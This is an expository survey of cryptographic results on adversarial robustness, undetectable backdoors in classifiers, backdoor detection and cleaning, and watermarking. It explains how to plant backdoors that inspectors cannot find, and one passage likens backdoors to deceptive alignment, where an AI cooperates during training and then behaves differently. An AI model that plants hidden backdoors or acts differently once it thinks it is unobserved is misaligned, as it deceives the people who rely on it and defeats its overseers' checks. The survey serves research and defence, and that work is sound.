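Without the label bit, this task would be too hard even for ordinary learning. Degwekar and colleagues therefore built another task, based on learning parity with noise, that has no label bit. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a secret linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Given enough samples, the learner can recover the code by Gaussian elimination and even generate new examples of both classes. But if the attacker flips a few bits at random, telling the classes apart becomes a version of learning parity with noise.

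The trapdoor in this task is a list of n secret checks, each of which tests whether the number of 1s in a small set of positions is even or odd. Every check comes out even in class 0 and odd in class 1. With n = 900, inputs have 7,200 bits and each check covers nine of them. Changing 30 bits alters at most 270 of the checks, so a majority vote of all 900 still gives the right class. A secure version would have to be much larger. This classifier tolerates far fewer changes than the one for the pseudorandom function, where the designers could choose the best available code.

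Some tasks have no fast robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues built such a task by replacing F with a function g that no efficient program can predict on typical inputs, even with a secret key. A classifier with unlimited time can decode x and compute g(x), but a fast one can only guess once the attacker erases the label. This result needs no cryptographic assumption, because a randomly chosen function is almost certain to be hard enough. The argument also works for time limits other than polynomial, as long as g is hard to predict within the limit and computable within a larger one. Whether a robust classifier exists can therefore depend on how long it may take to answer.

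### Classifiers with too little memory

A fast learner may find everything it needs but lack the space to store it. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) studies this case for attackers who choose the distance measure after training. This choice matters in practice because a person may fail to notice that someone has changed a few pixels, shifted an image slightly or rotated it, and no single distance measure captures all of these changes.

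In a small version of the task, each example consists of three encryptions of its label, each under a different key. The attacker may replace one of the three, and the distance measure determines which. A classifier that stores all three keys can decrypt all three encryptions and take a majority vote. If the learner knows the distance measure in advance, the classifier needs only one key, for an encryption the attacker can't replace. But if the classifier has room for only one key and the attacker chooses the measure afterwards, the attacker can choose a measure that allows replacing the encryption under that key, and swap in an encryption of the opposite label.

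The full construction has n positions and very long keys. It uses a form of encryption in which anyone who can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 must hold the entire key. The keys are random and can't be compressed, so a model's size limits how many it can store. The attacker finds out which keys the model contains by changing one position at a time and checking whether the classifier's accuracy changes. The attacker then picks a distance measure that leaves the positions that use those keys unprotected.

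Döttling and colleagues give an example with inputs of 10^7 bits. A model of 10^10 bits is robust if the learner knows the distance measure, but no model smaller than 2.5 × 10^12 bits is robust against a measure chosen later. Each sample also carries a small piece of the secret keys, and a fast learner can reconstruct all the keys from enough samples, so the number of samples is not the bottleneck.

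The idea comes from the bounded-storage model in cryptography, where attackers have limited memory and some protocols are secure without any hardness assumption. The classification result still needs a hardness assumption, such as that learning with errors is hard. It also depends on a rather extreme family of distance measures, in which changing a protected position uses up the attacker's whole budget and changing any other position uses almost none of it.

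### Whether such tasks occur outside cryptography

All of these tasks contain a secret that someone put there, and ordinary data may contain nothing similar. Bubeck and colleagues called whether it does the most important question for their thesis. They also found the question hard to state precisely, because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

The win-win theorem of Degwekar and colleagues gives a partial answer. It derives one-way functions from tasks of this kind, whether or not anyone built the tasks from cryptography. Suppose some classifier is right on at least 90% of inputs whatever the attacker does, but a single efficient attacker can alter inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier is right on at most 60%. The altered inputs from the two classes then differ greatly, yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, and the proof relies on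 both facts. The argument also works with other percentages, such as 99% for the robust classifier and up to 97% for the learned ones.

The result is called a "win-win" because, if a robust classifier exists, either an efficient learner can find one or the task provides new cryptography. Some tasks come close to providing public-key encryption. A sender could encrypt a bit by generating an example of the matching class and altering it, and the receiver could decrypt it with the robust classifier. But this works only if the sender can generate fresh examples and the receiver can create the task and its robust classifier together. That may be impossible when the task comes from nature.

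Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification produced one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption. They suggest, optimistically, that natural tasks with robust classifiers also have efficient ways to find them, and that researchers have not yet discovered the right algorithm. This is a judgement about images and does not follow from the theorem. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so getting one from image classification would be consistent with what they believe.

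The theorem also has conditions that real tasks may not meet. It requires one attacker that succeeds against every learned classifier without adapting to any of them, whereas attacks on neural networks are often tailored to the network. Degwekar and colleagues did not know whether tailored attacks would also imply one-way functions, though Głuch and colleagues later proved a similar converse for transferable attacks. A fast program must also be able to generate the examples. This condition matters because the task built on a random function g needs no cryptography, and no fast program can generate its examples.

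Learning can also be hard for reasons that don't yield cryptography. The win-win theorem assumes that typical tasks in a family are hard, but only the worst ones may be. For ordinary learning, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* uses NP-hardness alone to derive limits on learners that are short of both time and samples. Even under the optimistic reading, the learner is only guaranteed to run in polynomial time, which could still be far too slow to use.

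Robustness can also make learning easier. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) considers inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution. An earlier result bounds the time needed to learn a function in terms of its Gaussian surface area, which measures how much probability lies near the boundary between the two labels. A robust function keeps most inputs away from that boundary, so its surface area is small. Classes of robust functions are therefore efficiently learnable on Gaussian data, even when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. This is consistent with the task built on secret directions, because the inputs in that task only resemble a Gaussian cloud. However, the learner's classifier need not be robust itself. The paper raises the question of whether, for some classes of robust functions, efficient learners can succeed only by producing classifiers that are not robust.

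## Hidden backdoors, and whether a defender can remove what it cannot find

The learners so far were honest, and at worst short of time. But many organisations use models that somebody else has trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier with a backdoor. For any application, the firm can work out a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that turns a refusal into an approval, and it sells these changes to applicants. (An owner can also plant a backdoor in its own model to serve as a watermark.)

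The bank can estimate the classifier's error to within about one percentage point by testing it on 10,000 fresh labelled applications. But doctored applications almost never turn up by chance, so this test will not reveal the backdoor.

### What an inspector can establish

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can quickly turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time inspector can distinguish the two procedures' classifiers. A black-box inspector can only query the classifier, while a white-box inspector can also read its code and weights.

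Their first theorem shows, assuming only that one-way functions exist, that every training procedure has a backdoor that no efficient black-box inspector can detect. The construction reverses that of Garg and colleagues, whose classifier accepts an input only if it carries a valid signature. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, and then it changes its answer. It contains only the public key, so without the secret key no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers differ, although an exhaustive search would find one.

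This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning someone who has seen many doctored applications succeed still cannot doctor a new one. However, a white-box inspector may notice code for checking signatures, which a loan classifier does not need.

The second theorem covers white-box inspectors, but only for certain training methods. One is random Fourier features, which trains only the output layer of a network whose single hidden layer has random weights. The dishonest trainer runs this method faithfully on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key, a small vector, to an input then flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the answer.

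The weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise to any polynomial-time inspector, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points, and cryptographers also use them to build encryption that should resist quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that the same assumption makes the previous section's secret-direction task, due to Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, hard for every efficient robust learner, not only for statistical-query algorithms.

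The white-box backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both non-replicable and undetectable to white-box inspectors.

These theorems limit what any certificate of robustness can guarantee. Suppose an honest method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a dishonest trainer has an undetectable backdoor for that method. An efficient test that passes the honest classifiers must also pass the backdoored ones, in which every input has an adversarial example. This applies to every training method when the test can only query the classifier, but for tests that read the weights, the second theorem establishes it only for networks with random features. For the compressing networks described earlier,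 Bogdanov and colleagues built backdoors that even an inspector with unlimited time would miss.

The bank could instead ask for a cryptographic proof that the firm trained the model honestly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the white-box backdoor tampers only with them. Alam and Saalmann (2026) add in *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, that cryptography cannot stop a trainer from using false data and that these proofs are not yet efficient enough for large models.

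Further training by the bank may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent. A bank that trained such a network would at least notice that the training had no effect.

### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility with a game:

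1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a function f from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which.

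The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D.

The attacker must not know the trigger when choosing f. Otherwise, defense could be impossible even for a very simple class, such as the functions that output 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose f to output 1 on the trigger and f* to output 1 on some other random string. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random string, along with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

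Without a time limit, the defender's chance of losing is proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class, until it reaches 1/2. So the defender almost always wins if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension matters, as in PAC learning, because the defence works by learning. The defender evaluates the function on random inputs, uses the results to predict its value on the suspicious input, and raises the alarm if the actual value differs.

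A prediction can be wrong if one of the random inputs is a point where f* differs from f. The defender therefore limits the number of inputs used for each prediction, makes many predictions and takes a majority vote. If d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000, each prediction can use about 20,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games.

If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can make defence impossible. The attacker takes d points that the class shatters, makes D uniform over them, and chooses f to label them at random. Flipping the trigger's label produces another random labelling, so the defender cannot tell whether the function has a backdoor.

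### Between learning and obfuscation

The general defence takes exponential time, but if a class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that learner to make the predictions. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial.

The reverse does not hold in general. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2^n random functions on n bits, which no efficient learner can predict. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so no f* is close enough to f for the attacker to use, and the defender has nothing to detect. The proof uses the random-oracle model, an idealisation in which programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would be enough to prove the same result for ordinary programs.

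Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them. Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 2^(−60), and the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*. At least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger, and the trees disagree on all of them. This fraction can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 60. Since the trigger is random, its chance of reaching depth 30 or more in f is below one in a million. It therefore almost certainly reaches a depth greater than 30 in f*.

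The defender only has to run the tree once and raise the alarm if the leaf is at depth 30 or more. This is much faster than any learning algorithm, which would need many examples. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence "mechanistic" because the defender looks at how the function reaches its answer.

An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behavior, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. If such obfuscators and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the function that may contain a backdoor can be any polynomial-size circuit.

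The attacker starts with a clean program, an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function F with a secret key. To add the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which computes F everywhere except at the trigger x*, writes in the opposite of F(x*) as the program's answer there, and obfuscates the result. A third program, also obfuscated, uses the punctured key but has the correct bit written in. It computes the same function as the clean program, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the written bit. An efficient observer with the punctured key cannot distinguish F(x*) from a random bit, so the observer cannot tell whether the written bit is correct. The clean and backdoored programs are therefore indistinguishable too.

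This backdoor changes the answer on one of the 2^n inputs, and the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is only polynomial in n. A defender with unlimited time would therefore win almost every game, so the attacker depends entirely on the defender's time limit.

An efficient defender can thus protect a class whose functions are predictable from examples, but not one rich enough to conceal how its functions work. Some classes are hard to learn but can still be defended, because their functions' code reveals the trigger. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether circuits of logarithmic depth are such a class. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them, but they may be too simple to support obfuscation.

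The researchers study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would cooperate during training and behave differently once it found signs that training was over. They acknowledge the analogy is imperfect, because such a system need not work with a randomly chosen trigger. But a developer can observe the whole training process, which might help. In the obfuscation argument, for example, a defender who had the original key could compute F(x*) and see that the program's answer was wrong.

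### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might clean a model without first checking it for backdoors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the model's most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer. Then, by a theorem that Alam and Saalmann describe, the smoothed model gives that answer for every input within a distance of about 0.64 of the original. This can defeat a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input. But a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a target input, so that the model gets the noisy copies wrong too.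 The neighbourhood can be such a small share of all inputs that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

The alternative is to query the model far from the target, using an idea from the 1980s called random self-reduction. Suppose a program should multiply its input by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101, but an attacker has corrupted its answer for 30. The defender picks a random number, say 45, and runs the program on 45 and 86, which add up to 30 modulo 101. The answers are 12 and 97, which add up to 8 modulo 101, the correct answer for 30. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so if the attacker has corrupted 10% of inputs, the sum is correct at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many random choices is almost always right.

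Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require a cleaned model to be accurate and almost independent of the attacker's choices. The cleaned model must be nearly the same as one from a clean source that the defender fixed in advance, whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. The defender can test the supplied model's accuracy on fresh samples but must make some assumption about the true labelling. Cleaning must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the supplied one.

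The first method applies to labellings of n-bit inputs. Any such labelling is a weighted sum of parities, the odd-or-even functions from learning parity with noise. The method requires inputs to be uniformly random and every nonzero weight to be at least a threshold τ. A known algorithm queries the supplied model to find the parities with large weights. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker cannot influence it. The defender then estimates the weights from clean samples and discards the supplied model.

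Their other methods apply when the correct answer is a number given by a linear or polynomial function of the input. They repair one answer at a time instead of producing a new model. Inputs are drawn uniformly from a convex region of n-dimensional space, so the trick from the multiplication example can fail because the second query might fall outside the region. In the linear case, the defender instead picks two random points on a line through the target input, each of which, taken on its own, is uniformly distributed over the region. The defender fits a line to the model's answers at these two points and extends it to estimate the answer at the target. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates.

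The two points are usually far from the target. In a ten-dimensional ball, for example, fewer than one point in 1,000 lies within half the radius of the centre. Small errors in the two answers therefore grow considerably by the time the line reaches the target.

The table compares the costs, where δ is the largest error the defender will tolerate in a repaired answer.

| True labelling | Cost of cleaning | Cost of learning afresh | Accuracy the supplied model needs |
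|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no function of degree at most log n, such as a decision tree of depth log n | Polynomial time, with queries and clean samples | About n^(log n) time by a known method | Wrong on at most 1/(36n²) of inputs |
| Linear in n variables | A number of queries that does not depend on n, and no samples | At least on the order of n samples | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs |
| Polynomial of degree d in n variables | A number of queries proportional to d, and no samples | n to a power proportional to d, in samples | Within about δ/(nd²)^d on most inputs, with constants left out |

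The advantage in the first row depends on a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples. A version of the linear method that also uses clean samples reduces the growth in error from order n to order n^0.9 if the noise in the true labels is harmless. This version also guarantees that the repaired answers are right on average.

The accuracy requirements are strict. With n = 100, the yes-or-no classifier may be wrong on at most one input in 360,000. For repaired answers to be within 1 of the truth, the linear model must be within 1/2,000 of it on most inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate the threat with a hypothetical tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. Even if fraud followed one of their simple rules, that detector would be far too inaccurate to clean. They present their results as preliminary evidence that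 such methods could eventually work on real models. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure of this kind.

### Where cleaning cannot beat retraining

A cleaner's only advantage over a learner is that it can query a model that is mostly right. Two lower bounds show when this advantage disappears.

The first uses Feldman's 2009 theorem that querying the true labelling does not make learning substantially faster if the learner must work for every distribution. The learner can draw random examples, treat them as the whole distribution and answer its own queries from them. A cleaning method must therefore rely on some knowledge of the distribution, such as that inputs are uniform.

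The second bound applies when the true labelling is a completely random function on n bits. Its values on some inputs reveal nothing about its values on others, so a cleaner can do little more than collect values in a table. If the cleaner uses k samples and q queries, with k and q each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs, a learner without the model can do as well with about 2(k + q) samples.

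Both bounds apply to defenders who can only query the model. Christiano and colleagues' theorem on circuits is a similar negative result for defenders who can also read the code. It is consistent with the positive results on cleaning because the attacker has different powers in the two games. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the function, the trigger is random, and the defender must in effect recover the function's exact value on the trigger. In the cleaning game, the attacker chooses the target input but not the distribution or the true labelling. The cleaned model is allowed to be wrong on that input, provided the attacker did not cause the error.

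### Flagging an input or answering it anyway

A defender facing a suspicious input can refuse it or try to answer it correctly. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask when these two options are equally powerful. Their trainer is honest, so the danger comes only from the inputs. As in the adversarial defence described earlier, the attacker sees the trained model f before sending a batch of inputs. All parties run in polynomial time, and the defence may only rarely flag ordinary inputs.

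- In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch. The defence succeeds if the defender flags every batch on which f makes too many errors, except with small probability.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender also produces new answers. The defence succeeds if these answers are accurate or the defender flags the batch, again except with small probability.

A classification task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. A defender who can detect bad batches can mitigate by returning f's own answers along with the flag. Conversely, a defender who can mitigate can detect bad batches by comparing the new answers with f's. Suppose f and the new answers are each wrong on at most 2% of an ordinary batch. They then disagree on at most 4% of it, so the defender flags any batch where they disagree on more than 4%. If an attack makes f wrong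 on more than 7% of a batch while the new answers are wrong on at most 3%, the two disagree on more than 4%, so the defender flags the batch. Gluch and Goldwasser caution that the equivalence may not hold when the trainer is dishonest, as in the backdoor setting.

The comparison also fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers. Two good models will often answer the same prompt differently, so the defender would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

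Each input in this task has a level k and a short proof that its maker had access to k different signatures. The proof does not reveal the signatures. A correct answer is a similar proof for level k + ⌊√k⌋ or higher. Training examples supply the signatures, so a model trained on more examples can reach higher levels. Half of all inputs are encrypted in a way that lets the model compute an answer without decrypting them. High levels are exponentially rare, so a model that fails on them is still accurate on ordinary inputs.

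Suppose the trainer has collected 10,000 signatures. The attacker gives the model an input at level 1, then repeatedly feeds each answer back as the next input. After at most about 200 rounds, the attacker has an input that the model cannot answer, at a level of at most 10,000. The attacker encrypts this input and submits it. A detector can't tell it from an ordinary encrypted input, even with far more samples than the trainer used. But a defender who draws a few hundred fresh samples can collect 200 more signatures, enough to prove level 10,100 and answer the attacker's input. In general, if training uses K samples, mitigation needs only about √K more, and it works against any attacker who uses at most a small constant fraction of K samples.

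The proof assumes three cryptographic tools. The first is fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The proof uses an identity-based form of it, which lets the attacker check that the model fails on the encrypted input. The second is a system of short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can verify. The third is a signature scheme in which nobody without the secret key can produce a new signature, even on a message that has already been signed.

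The task is artificial, and mitigation succeeds on it because the defender has extra samples that the attacker has not seen. Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the trainer could get the same result by drawing these samples during training and keeping them secret. If the attacker could also study the stronger model, the same attack would produce an input that this model could not answer.

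## The theorem that every task has a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Głuch and colleagues imagine two employees working on their company's classifier. Alice plants a backdoor in it as a watermark and wants the backdoor to survive, while Bob wants to remove the backdoor to make the classifier robust. Bob finds that smoothing the classifier's answers destroys some of Alice's watermarks, but Alice finds that any watermark he can't remove leaves the classifier with a weakness he can't repair.

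Głuch and colleagues formalised this conflict in a theorem, published in final form at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. Which of these exist depends on the computing budgets of both sides. Christiano and colleagues' results on backdoors concern particular classes of functions and let the attacker choose the distribution of inputs, whereas in this theorem the attacker has to take the task as it is.

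### Three games and their budgets

Alice has S_A gates and Bob has S_B. In each game Alice sends Bob a batch x of q queries. Bob replies with answers y, and err(x, y) is the fraction of them that are wrong. A query with no defined correct label doesn't count as an error.

For a watermark, Alice also produces a classifier f, which Bob receives along with the batch. Four properties must hold:

- **Correctness:** f has error at most ε.
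- **Uniqueness:** some circuit of size S_A answers the batch with err(x, y) ≤ 2ε.
- **Unremovability:** every circuit of size S_B answers with err(x, y) > 2ε.
- **Undetectability:** no circuit of size S_B has more than a small advantage in telling the batch from q ordinary inputs.

The factor of 2 allows for chance variation. If ε is 1% and a batch has 1,000 ordinary inputs, a classifier with error ε makes about 10 mistakes. It makes more than 20 mistakes in fewer than one batch in 500.

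Uniqueness is meant to protect a competitor who trained a model independently from a false accusation of copying. It also requires Bob to have a smaller budget than Alice, so the definition covers only copiers with less computing power than the owner. If Bob had S_A gates too, he could run the circuit that uniqueness guarantees and answer the batch accurately, which would violate unremovability.

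Alice still has to turn Bob's errors into evidence. If he gets 300 of the 1,000 answers wrong, Alice can run the circuit from the uniqueness property, which makes at most 20 mistakes, and will find at least 280 disagreements with him. An independent competitor who makes at most 20 mistakes would disagree with her on at most 40 answers. But unremovability guarantees only that Bob makes more than 20 mistakes. If he makes 21, he may disagree with Alice no more often than an independent competitor would. Głuch and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the correct labels could judge such a case.

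In an adversarial defence, Bob trains f and Alice sees it before she chooses her batch. Bob then outputs a bit b, where b = 1 means he believes he is under attack.

- **Correctness:** f has error at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the batch consists of ordinary inputs, b = 0.
- **Soundness:** for every Alice of size S_A, either f is wrong on at most 7ε of the batch or b = 1.

In a transferable attack, Alice sends only a batch, and Bob answers it with any model he can build.

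- **Transferability:** every circuit of size S_B answers with err(x, y) > 2ε.
- **Undetectability:** no circuit of size S_B has more than a small advantage in telling the batch from ordinary inputs.

A transferable attack resembles a watermark, but it doesn't include a classifier or require uniqueness. Nobody within the time budget can answer its queries well, including people who have never seen Alice's model. The queries therefore can't prove theft, because honest competitors fail on them too.

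### The theorem and its learning time

The theorem sets the sizes of the two sides from a single budget S. The smaller size can be any that grows more slowly than √S/log S.

| Scheme | Alice's size | Bob's size |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | Below √S/log S |
| Adversarial defence | Below √S/log S | O(S), a constant times S |
| Transferable attack | S | S |

Every task that some learner can learn to error ε has at least one of these schemes. In the first two rows, the party using the scheme has a budget slightly larger than the square of its opponent's. In the third row, the budgets are equal.

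In the informal statement, S is the learning time, a circuit size at which some learner reaches error ε with high probability, so the budgets scale with the task's difficulty. A circuit of a million gates might be a powerful attacker on a task that takes a thousand gates to learn, but a negligible one on a task that takes 10^20. The theorem also applies at every budget above the learning time, and the outcome may change as S grows. The same task can also have both a watermark and a defence.

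*Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety*, an early poster on the theorem by Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan, stresses that a task with no defence must have either a watermark or a transferable attack. Without the theorem, we would know only that every attempted defence fails against some attacker, perhaps a different one each time. The theorem guarantees a single watermark or transferable attack that works against every opponent within the time limit.

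### The game behind the proof

The proof combines the watermark and the defence in one game. Alice chooses a circuit that produces a classifier f and a batch x. Bob chooses a circuit that receives f and a batch, and returns answers y and a bit b. Both circuits have the smaller size, which we can call s. A fair coin decides whether Bob receives Alice's batch or an ordinary one, and he isn't told which. He wins in any of these cases:

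- f has error above ε.
- The batch is Alice's, and Bob either answers with error at most 2ε or sets b = 1.
- The batch is ordinary, and Bob answers with error at most 2ε and sets b = 0.

Bob's score is his probability of winning:

G(A, B) = ½·Pr[err(f) > ε, or err(x, y) ≤ 2ε, or b = 1] + ½·Pr[err(f) > ε, or both err(x, y) ≤ 2ε and b = 0],

where x is Alice's batch in the first term and an ordinary batch in the second.

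Bob can score 1/2 by always setting b = 1, because he then wins on all of Alice's batches. To do better, he has to answer Alice's queries correctly or recognise them as hers. If he can do this against every Alice, he meets most of the requirements for a defence; otherwise, some Alice meets most of those for a watermark.

There are only finitely many circuits of size s, so by the minimax theorem the game has a value V. Alice has a mixed strategy, meaning a random choice among her circuits with fixed probabilities, that keeps every Bob's average score at or below V. Bob also has a mixed strategy, which scores at least V on average against every Alice. These guarantees hold even if the players announce their probabilities in advance.

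That last point matters because a watermarking scheme must withstand even a thief who has studied how it works.

### Small strategies and the origin of the square

An optimal mixed strategy might involve an enormous number of circuits, and a scheme that contained them all would far exceed the budget. Lipton and Young solved this problem in 1994. They showed that if the opponent has c possible strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player can come within η of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of only

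k = ln(c)/(2η²)

strategies, rounded up.

This follows from drawing the list at random from the optimal mixed strategy. Against one fixed opponent, the average payoff over k draws is worse than its expected value by more than η with probability at most e^(−2kη²). With c opponents, the chance that the list does this badly against at least one of them is at most c·e^(−2kη²). Once k exceeds ln(c)/(2η²), this bound is below 1, so there must be a list that doesn't do this badly against any opponent. With η = 0.1, a list of 346 is enough against a thousand possible opponents, and a list of 691 is enough against a million.

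The next step is to count the circuits. Each of the s gates computes AND, OR or NOT and takes its inputs from at most about s earlier points in the circuit. That gives roughly 3s² choices per gate and (3s²)^s circuits in all, which is about 2^(s log s) if we ignore a constant in the exponent. The logarithm of this number is proportional to s log s, and so is the length of the list. Each circuit on the list has s gates. The whole mixed strategy therefore fits into a circuit of size about

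s × s log s = s² log s.

If s is √S/log S, this comes to about S/(2 log S), which stays below S even with the constant factors included, once S is large enough. The square appears because the number of circuits on the list and the size of each one must both grow in proportion to the size of the opponents.

The constants are large. The first version of the proof, from October 2024, uses η = 1/256. By the count above, there are at most about 10^448 circuits of 100 gates, so the list needs about 34 million circuits, or 3.4 billion gates in total. Beating opponents of 200 gates by the same method takes about 15 billion gates, more than four times as many.

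### From the value to a scheme

The proof splits the game's possible values at about 19/24. The details below follow the October 2024 version, which allows for small approximation errors that we can mostly ignore.

Suppose first that the value is at least 19/24. Bob then has a mixed strategy of size at most S that scores this much against every Alice of size s. He uses it to build a defence:

1. Train a classifier f with an honest learner and show it to Alice.
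2. Receive her batch x and run the mixed strategy on f and x, which gives answers y and a bit b.
3. Raise the alarm if b = 1, or if y and f(x) differ on more than 3ε of the batch.

To check completeness, suppose Alice trains f honestly and sends ordinary inputs. Bob may win every time the batch counts as hers. When it counts as ordinary, he wins only if he answers well and sets b = 0, which happens with some probability p. His score is therefore at most 1/2 + p/2. Since it is also at least 19/24, p is at least 14/24. When he does both, y is wrong on at most 2ε of the batch. If f is wrong on at most ε of it, y and f differ on at most 3ε, so Bob raises no alarm. The probability in the theorem is 13/24, which leaves 1/24 for failures.

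The soundness proof starts with an attacker of size s who makes f err on more than 7ε of the batch without setting off the alarm. Since y differs from f(x) on at most 3ε of the batch, y must be wrong on more than 4ε. An Alice who trained f honestly and then used this attack would therefore beat Bob whenever the attack succeeded. If the attack succeeds with probability p, Bob's score is at most 1 − p/2, so p can be at most 10/24, while the theorem's bound is 11/24.

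The alarm in step 3 compares two sets of answers, so it would often go off on generative tasks, where good answers can differ. Głuch and colleagues attribute the difficulty with these tasks to the difference between producing a good answer and judging one. The two problems are equivalent in classification, which has few possible labels. For generative tasks, there is no clear formal way to turn a solution to one problem into a solution to the other, so the proof doesn't carry over automatically.

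If the value is below 19/24, Alice has a mixed strategy of size at most S that keeps every Bob of size s to a score of at most 19/24. Three of the four watermark properties should then follow.

The proof of correctness uses a Bob who returns f(x) and tosses a coin to choose b. He always wins if f is inaccurate and wins about half the time if it is accurate. If f is accurate with probability p, his score is about 1 − p/2. This is at most 19/24, so p is at least 10/24.

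The proof of undetectability uses a Bob who again returns f(x) but sets b by running a distinguisher on the batch. His score is at least about the probability that the distinguisher is right, so no distinguisher of size s can be right more than 19/24 of the time.

The argument for unremovability in the October 2024 version has a gap. According to the argument, a copier who answers Alice's batch accurately more than 19/24 of the time would also score above 19/24 once the case b = 0 is included. But half the score depends on ordinary batches, where the copier may do badly. Suppose there are two labels and f is wrong on all of Alice's queries. A copier who reverses every answer f gives is then right on all of Alice's queries but wrong on nearly all ordinary inputs, and so scores only about 1/2.

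To repair the argument, we can have Alice toss a fair coin to decide whether to send her special batch or an ordinary one. The probability that a copier answers well is then an average over the two kinds of batch. That average can't exceed the copier's score in the game, so it is at most 19/24. Mixing in ordinary batches also makes Alice's queries harder to detect. Głuch and colleagues use the same method in one of their examples of a watermark.

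The only property left to check is uniqueness. If some circuit of size S answers Alice's batch with error at most 2ε at least 21/24 of the time, Alice has a watermark. Otherwise every circuit of size S exceeds that error at least 3/24 of the time. Alice can then send the batch without f as a transferable attack, since withholding f can't make Bob's task easier.

### Why the first version had a super-polynomial gap

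The October 2024 version stated the theorem in terms of running times. In place of S it had a time T, and in place of √S/log S it had

t = T^(1/√log T).

Taking logarithms gives log t = √(log T), so log T = (log t)² and T = t^(log t). The stronger party therefore needed a super-polynomial advantage over the weaker one, whereas the final version requires only a slightly more than quadratic advantage.

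The reason is a rule about which circuits the parties may use. For a single fixed task, a large enough circuit can have the correct labelling built into it. Such a circuit learns nothing, but it would count as a defence or as a way to remove a watermark. To exclude such circuits, the first version required every circuit to have a very short description. For a circuit of size T, a second circuit of size at most 100·log T had to be able to output any gate of the first. Głuch and colleagues note that real learning programs also have short descriptions, since the code for gradient descent is far shorter than the number of steps it takes to run.

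The rule leaves only 2^(100 log t), or t^100, circuits of size t to count in the proof, so a list of strategies with length proportional to log t is enough. But the mixed strategy must also obey the rule. Its description contains a description of each circuit on the list, and each of these has length proportional to log t, so the total length is proportional to (log t)². The permitted length is proportional to log T, so log T must be about as large as (log t)², which gives T = t^(log t). A much smaller T would be enough to run the strategy, and the extra time is needed only because the rule allows a larger circuit a longer description.

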